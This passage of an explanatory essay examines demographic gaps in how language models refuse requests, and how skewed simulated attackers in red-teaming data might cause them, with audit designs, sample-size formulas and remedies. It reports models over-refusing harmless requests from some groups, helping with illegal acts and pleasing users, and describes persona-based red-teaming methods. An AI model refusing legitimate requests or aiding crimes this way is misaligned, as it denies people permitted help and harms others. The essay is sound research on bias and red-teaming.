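Refusal rates can also vary with the people shown in an image. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about pictures of people from five racial and ethnic groups. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of questions about any group. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people.

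Some questions asked about a person's qualities, and refusing to judge those from a face is reasonable, but refusing more often for some faces than for others is harder to justify. Liao and colleagues used ten computer-generated images per group and found that the gap persisted with ten real photographs per group. These samples are small, and details such as lighting or clothing could account for part of the difference. The models refused most often for Asian people, whom stereotypes rarely portray as criminals, so stereotypes about criminality are unlikely to be the cause.

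### How a group can get more of both errors

In these studies, models refuse some disadvantaged users more often and give others more help with crimes. Claude 3 Opus refused more harmless questions from people with little education, while GPT-4o gave more help with illegal acts to people in low-status jobs. The same users could experience both errors, but these findings involve different models and different requests, and none of the studies reports an increase in both errors for the same users of one model.

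One way this could happen is that a model understands a group's requests less well. In this invented example, a model gives each request a danger score and refuses if the score is above 1.5. In standard English, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3. In a dialect that the model reads badly, the averages move towards each other, to 0.75 and 2.25. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then

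false refusal = 1 − Φ(threshold − average score of harmless requests)

harmful compliance = Φ(threshold − average score of harmful requests)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Requests in | Threshold | False refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| The dialect | 1.5 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| The dialect | 2.25 | 6.7% | 50% |

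The model refuses harmless requests and helps with harmful ones more than three times as often when the user writes in dialect. Raising the refusal threshold for these users brings false refusals back down, but the model then helps with half of their harmful requests. To reduce both errors, the developer has to make the model better at understanding the dialect.

By contrast, a cue that is overrepresented in attack data raises false refusals but lowers harmful compliance, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. If both error rates are high for a group, an overrepresented cue can't be the whole explanation.

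Training against skewed attackers could make a model refuse the same group too often on one topic and too rarely on another. If every simulated attacker from one country is a hacker, the target model might learn to refuse innocent programming questions from people there but still help them with tax fraud, because none of the attackers asked for that. Different cues could also have opposite effects on the same person, who might be refused more often after mentioning that they are Black and less often after writing in dialect.

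### Possible causes of the gaps

None of these studies traces a gap to simulated attackers. Except for the extra safety training in the EVIL study and the fairness fine-tuning of Llama, they tested models as their makers had released them, without access to the attacks used in training. The gaps have several other plausible causes:

- Developers do most of their safety training in English, which would explain the results in Tajik and Yoruba without any skew in who the attackers are.
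- Models associate certain words with sensitive subjects, as the difference between "black person" and "african-american person" suggests.
- Models learn to please the user. GPT-3.5's political refusals fit this well, because it mostly refused to argue for positions that the user would dislike.
- Models learn stereotypes about competence from ordinary text. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suspect the people who rate answers during training, who may reward a model for confirming what they already believe.

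Simulated attackers might explain the EVIL results more easily than the others. GPT-4o and o3-mini were more careful with white users, and models were generally more careful with young adults and people in prestigious jobs. If developers trained models on attackers like the mostly young, white and educated people in the study by Amidei and colleagues, the models would have been trained most to refuse people from those groups.

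But nobody outside the companies knows whether they used invented attackers for these models, and the explanation doesn't fit every result. The people models invent also lean progressive, so few of them are probably devout, yet the models were more careful with religious users. To test the explanation, someone would have to train two copies of a model on attacks that differ only in who the attackers are, then compare which users each copy refuses.

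## How to measure the skew and correct it

A developer can measure the skew in its simulated attackers by counting how many belong to each demographic or cultural group, which requires no access to the target model. Testing whether the target model treats groups of users differently takes thousands of prompts. Showing that skewed attackers caused the difference takes even more work, because the developer has to train several models and compare them.

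### Counting the attackers

The developer starts by asking the generating model to describe, say, 1,000 people who want help with fraud, without mentioning age, sex, religion or country. The developer then asks, in otherwise identical words, for 1,000 people who want help with something harmless, such as a household budget. The developer also records any refusals, since they leave gaps in the finished set.

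The next step is to label each person's attributes. Le Jeune and colleagues used small models to do this for *StereoTales*. In 8.7% of the labels they checked by hand, the models had answered "unknown" although a person could work out the value, mostly for attributes such as marital status, parenthood and sexual orientation.

Missing values can make a skew appear where there is none. Suppose a model generates 1,000 fraudsters, of whom 50 are openly Muslim, 50 are openly Christian and 900 have no stated religion. Half of the fraudsters with a known religion are Muslim, but only 5% of all the fraudsters are openly Muslim. An audit should report both figures. Le Jeune and colleagues looked for uneven gaps of this kind and found none, but they checked only 30 stories, in two of their ten languages. People would have to check roughly 460 labels in each language to measure a labelling error rate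 of about 5% to within two percentage points.

The attack prompts need their own labels, because the target model sees only the prompts.

Next, the developer compares the counts with a standard chosen beforehand and with the harmless characters the same model writes. Suppose 35% of the fraudsters come from a country with 10% of the product's users. If 30% of the characters in the model's household-budget prompts come from there too, the model overrepresents that country whatever the subject. The skew in the harmless prompts affects how much harm the skew in the attacks can do in training. If the model writes 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts at these rates, and every prompt shows its writer's country, 54% of the prompts from that country are harmful, close to the overall 50%. If the harmless prompts come from real users instead, the figure is 78%.

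Real models show similar patterns. In the English stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected, 37% of the characters with a known origin came from South or Central America and 33% from North America, although the prompts specified the origin in about one story in seven. An auditor who found the same shares among simulated fraudsters might wrongly conclude that the models link Latin Americans with fraud.

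Testing many groups also produces false alarms. *StereoTales* has 79 attribute values, so an audit that tested each at the usual 5% level would flag about four by chance. Le Jeune and colleagues first tested whether an attribute varied at all and only then looked for the values responsible, correcting for the number of tests.

The developer has to repeat the count for every language and every generating model. In Hindi stories, 84% of characters with a known origin came from southern Asia. In Portuguese stories, 80% came from Latin America and only 3% from Europe, so almost any Portuguese set would look skewed compared with users in Lisbon. A developer with little money could start with one language from a group whose harmful associations overlap heavily, such as French, Italian and Dutch.

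### Swapping identities

The developer tests whether the target model reacts to identity by sending it a fixed set of requests and changing only the identity cue. The same question about medication doses might come with a Nigerian name, a Korean name, no name, or an irrelevant detail such as a favourite colour. The version with the colour shows how much the answers change when any text is added, a comparison missing from the audit of emergency calls.

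Each group needs several cues, each in several wordings. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) treats stability under rewording as a basic condition for trusting simulated people. Refusals also depend on wording, as the different refusal rates for "black person" and "african-american person" show.

The developer should also run each prompt more than once. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), which tested requests to transform images, found that a model could refuse a prompt in one run and accept it in another. Gemini was more consistent than GPT. GPT also refused requests involving gay and straight identities at different rates. If the developer runs each prompt only once, random variation could look like a gap between groups or hide a real one.

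The requests should range from harmless to harmful, with plenty of ambiguous ones, so that the test captures both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* scored both errors for prompts about racial, religious, gender and disability groups, and found gaps in protection that don't show up in overall toxicity scores. The same scoring would work when the user belongs to the group. Deng and colleagues also recommend listing the personas that failed to get a harmful answer, so that readers don't take the results as a ranking of which groups make the best attackers.

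### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the target model refuses 5% of harmless prompts from one group and 8% from another. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and at least an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of prompts needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions. With 0.05 and 0.08, this gives 7.85 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,060 prompts per group.

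| Refusal rates to tell apart | Prompts per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 1,060 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,160 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 0.34% and 0.68% | 6,890 |

The last row starts from the false refusal rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 with its app's instructions. A model that rarely refuses anything harmless could refuse one group twice as often as another, and a test with 1,000 prompts per group would probably miss the difference.

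Comparing ten groups with a common baseline requires a stricter test, which raises the required sample from 1,060 to about 1,790. Repeated runs of a prompt can't replace new prompts. If a developer runs 106 prompts ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.8, the 1,060 answers carry only about as much information as 130 independent ones.

Swapping identities within the same request means the test needs fewer requests, because the content no longer varies between groups. Suppose the model refuses both versions of 4% of requests, only the first group's version of 1%, and only the second group's version of 4%. The refusal rates are still 5% and 8%, but about 430 requests, each in two versions, are enough to detect the difference.

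### Training models on matched attackers

An identity swap can show that a finished model treats two groups differently, but not why. To test the whole process from training data to output, a researcher would have to control the attacks that the model learns from. No published study appears to have done this, though the design is fairly simple.

The researcher asks a model to invent malicious users, without specifying their identities, and to write attacks for them. These attacks form the skewed set. To make the balanced set, the researcher copies the attacks and changes only the identity cues, so that each group's share of the attacks equals its share of the harmless prompts. The researcher then trains separate copies of one base model on the two sets, with the same refusals and harmless examples, and uses new prompts to measure how often each trained model refuses harmless requests and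 complies with harmful ones for each group.

Copying the attack text into the balanced set keeps motive and wording the same, so neither can cause a difference in refusals. Attacks generated from scratch would be more natural but would differ in both. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) similarly built its training variants from a single safety dataset, though to study a different question.

If the hypothesis is right, the models trained on the skewed set will refuse more harmless prompts from the overrepresented groups and help less with their harmful ones. The effect should be largest for ambiguous requests. If the two sets of models behave alike, either the cues were too rare in the attacks or the models learned to ignore them. The researcher can tell these explanations apart by increasing the share of attacks that contain cues. Retraining both versions with benign twins would test the most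 obvious remedy in the same experiment.

Small open models would be enough for a first attempt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that learned from pairs of toxic prompts and refusals. They became much safer but also refused more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, so the researcher should test copies saved during training. Effects should be easier to detect in models that refuse this much, but we could infer little about a commercial model from the size of those effects.

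Comparing models takes more data than comparing groups. Suppose the balanced model refuses every group 5% of the time, while the skewed model refuses one group 8% of the time and the rest 5%. Showing that the gap between groups differs between the two models takes about 1,880 prompts per group for each model, unless the prompts are paired.

Training is also partly random, and using more prompts doesn't reduce that variation. If the gap between groups had a standard deviation of two points across otherwise identical training runs, five runs of each of the two versions would leave a standard error of about 1.3 points on the difference between them, so a three-point effect would barely stand out. Training both versions with and without benign twins would already require 20 models.

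### Choosing attributes before the model writes

The most direct way to correct skewed personas is to stop the generating model from choosing their attributes. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) describes a tool that does this. The user writes a file that lists the possible values of each attribute and their probabilities, such as 40% women, 40% men and 20% non-binary people. A program draws a set of tags for each persona from that file, and a language model then turns the tags into a description.

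A model also checks the tags before writing and discards personas with contradictory or highly improbable combinations. This check could reintroduce a stereotype. If the program draws 500 men and 500 women as bomb makers, and the model rejects 5% of the men and 30% of the women as improbable, only 42% of the remaining personas are women. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues don't report how many personas the check removed, so a developer who uses this method should count the tags again after the check.

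The descriptions also differed between men and women. Across 1,000 personas, the word "resilient" appeared 110 times for women and 45 times for men, and "dynamic" appeared 297 times for women and 151 times for men. The paper calls the differences marginal, because no adjective's share of the total differed by more than about two percentage points. But a word used twice as often for one sex as for the other could easily become an identity cue in an attack prompt. The study also didn't compare its personas with ones a model had invented freely, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

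*Persona Generators* (2026) likewise separates choosing broad characteristics from writing the personas, and lets the developer set limits between the two steps. The method aims to cover the full range of possible people, including hostile ones that a model's safety training usually suppresses, so it could help when simulated attackers are too nice.

Choosing attributes in advance takes little computing time. Deciding on their probabilities is harder, because the developer has to choose a standard and defend it.

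### Changing the instructions

A developer can also leave demographics out and describe only what attackers want and how they behave. The PersonaTeaming results suggest that an attacker's motive affects whether attacks succeed more than identity does, though that evidence is weak. Deng and colleagues advise describing a persona's situation, such as working night shifts or distrusting institutions after a bad experience, instead of what the persona's group is supposedly like.

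Leaving identity out of the attacker's description is probably the best default for training data, since an attack without an identity cue can't teach the target model anything about a group. It also takes little effort, but the generating model may still infer a typical person from the motive, as GPT-4o did from questionnaire answers, and write in that person's voice. The developer therefore has to check the finished prompts for identity cues, and needs a separate test set with identities to find out whether the target model treats groups differently.

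The prompt can include a sentence telling the model to avoid stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues tried this with 23 models and 3,555 story prompts. The number of unusually common pairs of attributes fell clearly, from 393 to 327. The number of harmful pairs fell from 94 to 81, but after correction for multiple tests, that drop could be due to chance. The instruction also changed which stereotypes appeared, with 30 harmful pairs disappearing and 17 new ones appearing.

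A second instruction left the number of harmful pairs at 94. The main text of the paper describes it as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but according to the appendix, it told the models to focus on "fairness and objectivity". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether asking for diversity works. Any instruction of this kind could also overcorrect, so the developer should repeat the count after adding one.

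Basing scenarios on real cases would leave the generating model less to invent. Three practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study suggested that the tool draw on unusual incidents that a company's own team had collected. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, four of whom already built datasets from people's conversations with models and valued these datasets as more authentic.

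Neither study measured whether real cases reduce skew. Real cases should make the simulated attackers' methods and motives more realistic, but they would also bring in the biases of misuse records, so the developer should replace any identities in them. Reviewing the material can also take a lot of work. One practitioner ran a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far too many for people to read.

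### Changing the training set

Benign twins act later in the chain and can help even when the attackers remain skewed. Their number follows from the counts in the audit. If a cue appears in a share s of the attacks, and in h of the N harmless prompts, the developer has to add

t = (s × N − h) ÷ (1 − s)

harmless prompts with the cue to make its share equal in both sets. With a name in 30% of the attacks and in 30 of 1,000 harmless prompts, that is 270 ÷ 0.7, or about 386 twins.

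Twins are better supported than the other remedies, because adding harmless examples reduced errors in both toxicity classifiers and refusal training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes that refusal training changes how a model responds to every prompt it represents similarly to the training prompts, so it also refuses harmless prompts that are close to the toxic ones. Twins help by supplying the missing harmless examples close to the toxic prompts. Their main drawbacks are that people have to check that they are harmless, and that the model becomes somewhat less resistant to attacks, an effect Xue and colleagues also observed.

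Mixing several generating models averages their skews, so it doesn't remove a bias they share. If four models give one country 40%, 35%, 30% and 35% of the fraudsters, and the standard is 10%, an equal mixture still gives it 35%. Many biases are shared, and some of the harmful associations in *StereoTales* appeared in all 23 models.

Mixing generators works better when their biases point in opposite directions, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's and GPT-4o's do for the share of women among offenders. But if one model writes most of the women and another most of the men, sex will correlate with writing style, and the target model might learn to associate the two. The developer can avoid this by choosing the attackers' attributes before generating any text and giving every generator the same mix.

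Outsiders may also have difficulty getting access to several models. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned their lab from its API after flagging the harmful content that their red-teaming study needed.

### Inventing offenders for the sake of balance

A developer who gives every group an equal share of the simulated attackers will invent terrorists and poisoners from groups with no known link to those crimes. Critics could reasonably call the result false and insulting.

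Deng and colleagues regard a persona's identity as "part of the test condition, not part of the threat model". This reasoning works well for a swap test, which sends the same harmful request under many names to see whether the answer changes, without implying anything about who commits the crime. It works less well for their own method, PersonaTeaming, which picks experts to suit each harm, so identity can enter through the choice of attacker.

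If the harmless prompts in the training data have the same mix of groups as the attacks, the invented attackers shouldn't teach the model to suspect any group. But if the aim is only to teach refusal, the developer usually doesn't need to give the attackers an identity. Leaving out identity cues avoids both insulting a group and the risk of teaching the model to suspect it.

Some harms are harder to separate from identity. A simulated recruiter for a jihadist or white-supremacist group has to talk about religion or race, and swapping in a different group would produce nonsense. In these cases the developer should keep the identity and focus on harmless twins, such as a Muslim user who asks how to organise a mosque's youth club.

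### What people can add

Human attackers are skewed too. The 38,961 attacks that Anthropic released in 2022 reflect the people it could recruit and what those people thought to try. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed practitioners and found that those who used people to judge the results often relied on students or colleagues, and that most had no particular criteria for choosing them. The interviewers also found that the question of whom a risk would affect often went unaddressed.

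Deng and colleagues tested a mixed approach with 11 people who evaluate AI systems in industry. The participants first rewrote harmful prompts by hand, then used a tool with fixed categories of harm and attack styles, and finally wrote their own personas for a model to build on. All but one based a persona on themselves, usually with hobbies and details of their background. When they wrote about somebody else, they focused on that person's expertise. One participant invented a multilingual spy who posed as an English teacher in Moscow, which suggests that people can produce stock villains as readily as models do.

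Participants also attacked less boldly when writing as themselves. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. Attackers based on real testers might therefore be more authentic and less stereotyped than fictional ones, but also milder.

Participants who edited the model's prompts more had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.79, while those who wrote more personas had fewer. This is only tentative evidence for refining attacks instead of adding personas. The persona session lasted only about 30 minutes, so time spent on new personas left less for editing, and the study had just 11 participants, recruited through the researchers' own network. One participant observed that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found for identity groups in general.

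People who belong to a group can help with that problem. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 South Koreans who had experienced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini produce stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

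Many attacks drew on personal experience. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to imagine such a parent talking to a friend after an interview. A model could have written that scene, but a developer elsewhere might never have thought to ask for it. But the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how much the participants' background improved their attacks. It also tested for prejudice in the answers rather than help with crimes.

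Participants' distress and negative feelings each rose by about one standard deviation. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although their individual self-esteem didn't change measurably. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. The study had no control group, so some of the change could come from 45 minutes of any demanding work, but that wouldn't easily explain the lower opinion of their own group. Participants also reported a sense of agency from protecting others, and 14 wanted more time.

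These effects appeared despite unusually careful safeguards. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, monitored the others for distress, let them stop at any time with full pay, and provided a rest break, a debriefing and contacts for free counselling. Participants received $38 for a session of 2 to 2.5 hours, which comes to about $15 in payments per successful attack, before staff costs.

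At that price, human-written attacks can't replace model-written ones in large training sets, and exposing members of a group to thousands of insults would be hard to justify anyway. Group members' knowledge is probably more useful in smaller jobs, such as checking personas for caricature or deciding whether a prompt in their dialect is harmless, which would also expose them to less abuse.

Members of a group can correct a skewed set of simulated attackers only if the developer shows them the set before the model learns from it. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and attended three public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that the public tests systems that companies have already built and has no direct say in those still under development. By the time the public tests a system, its developer has already used the simulated attackers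 to train it.
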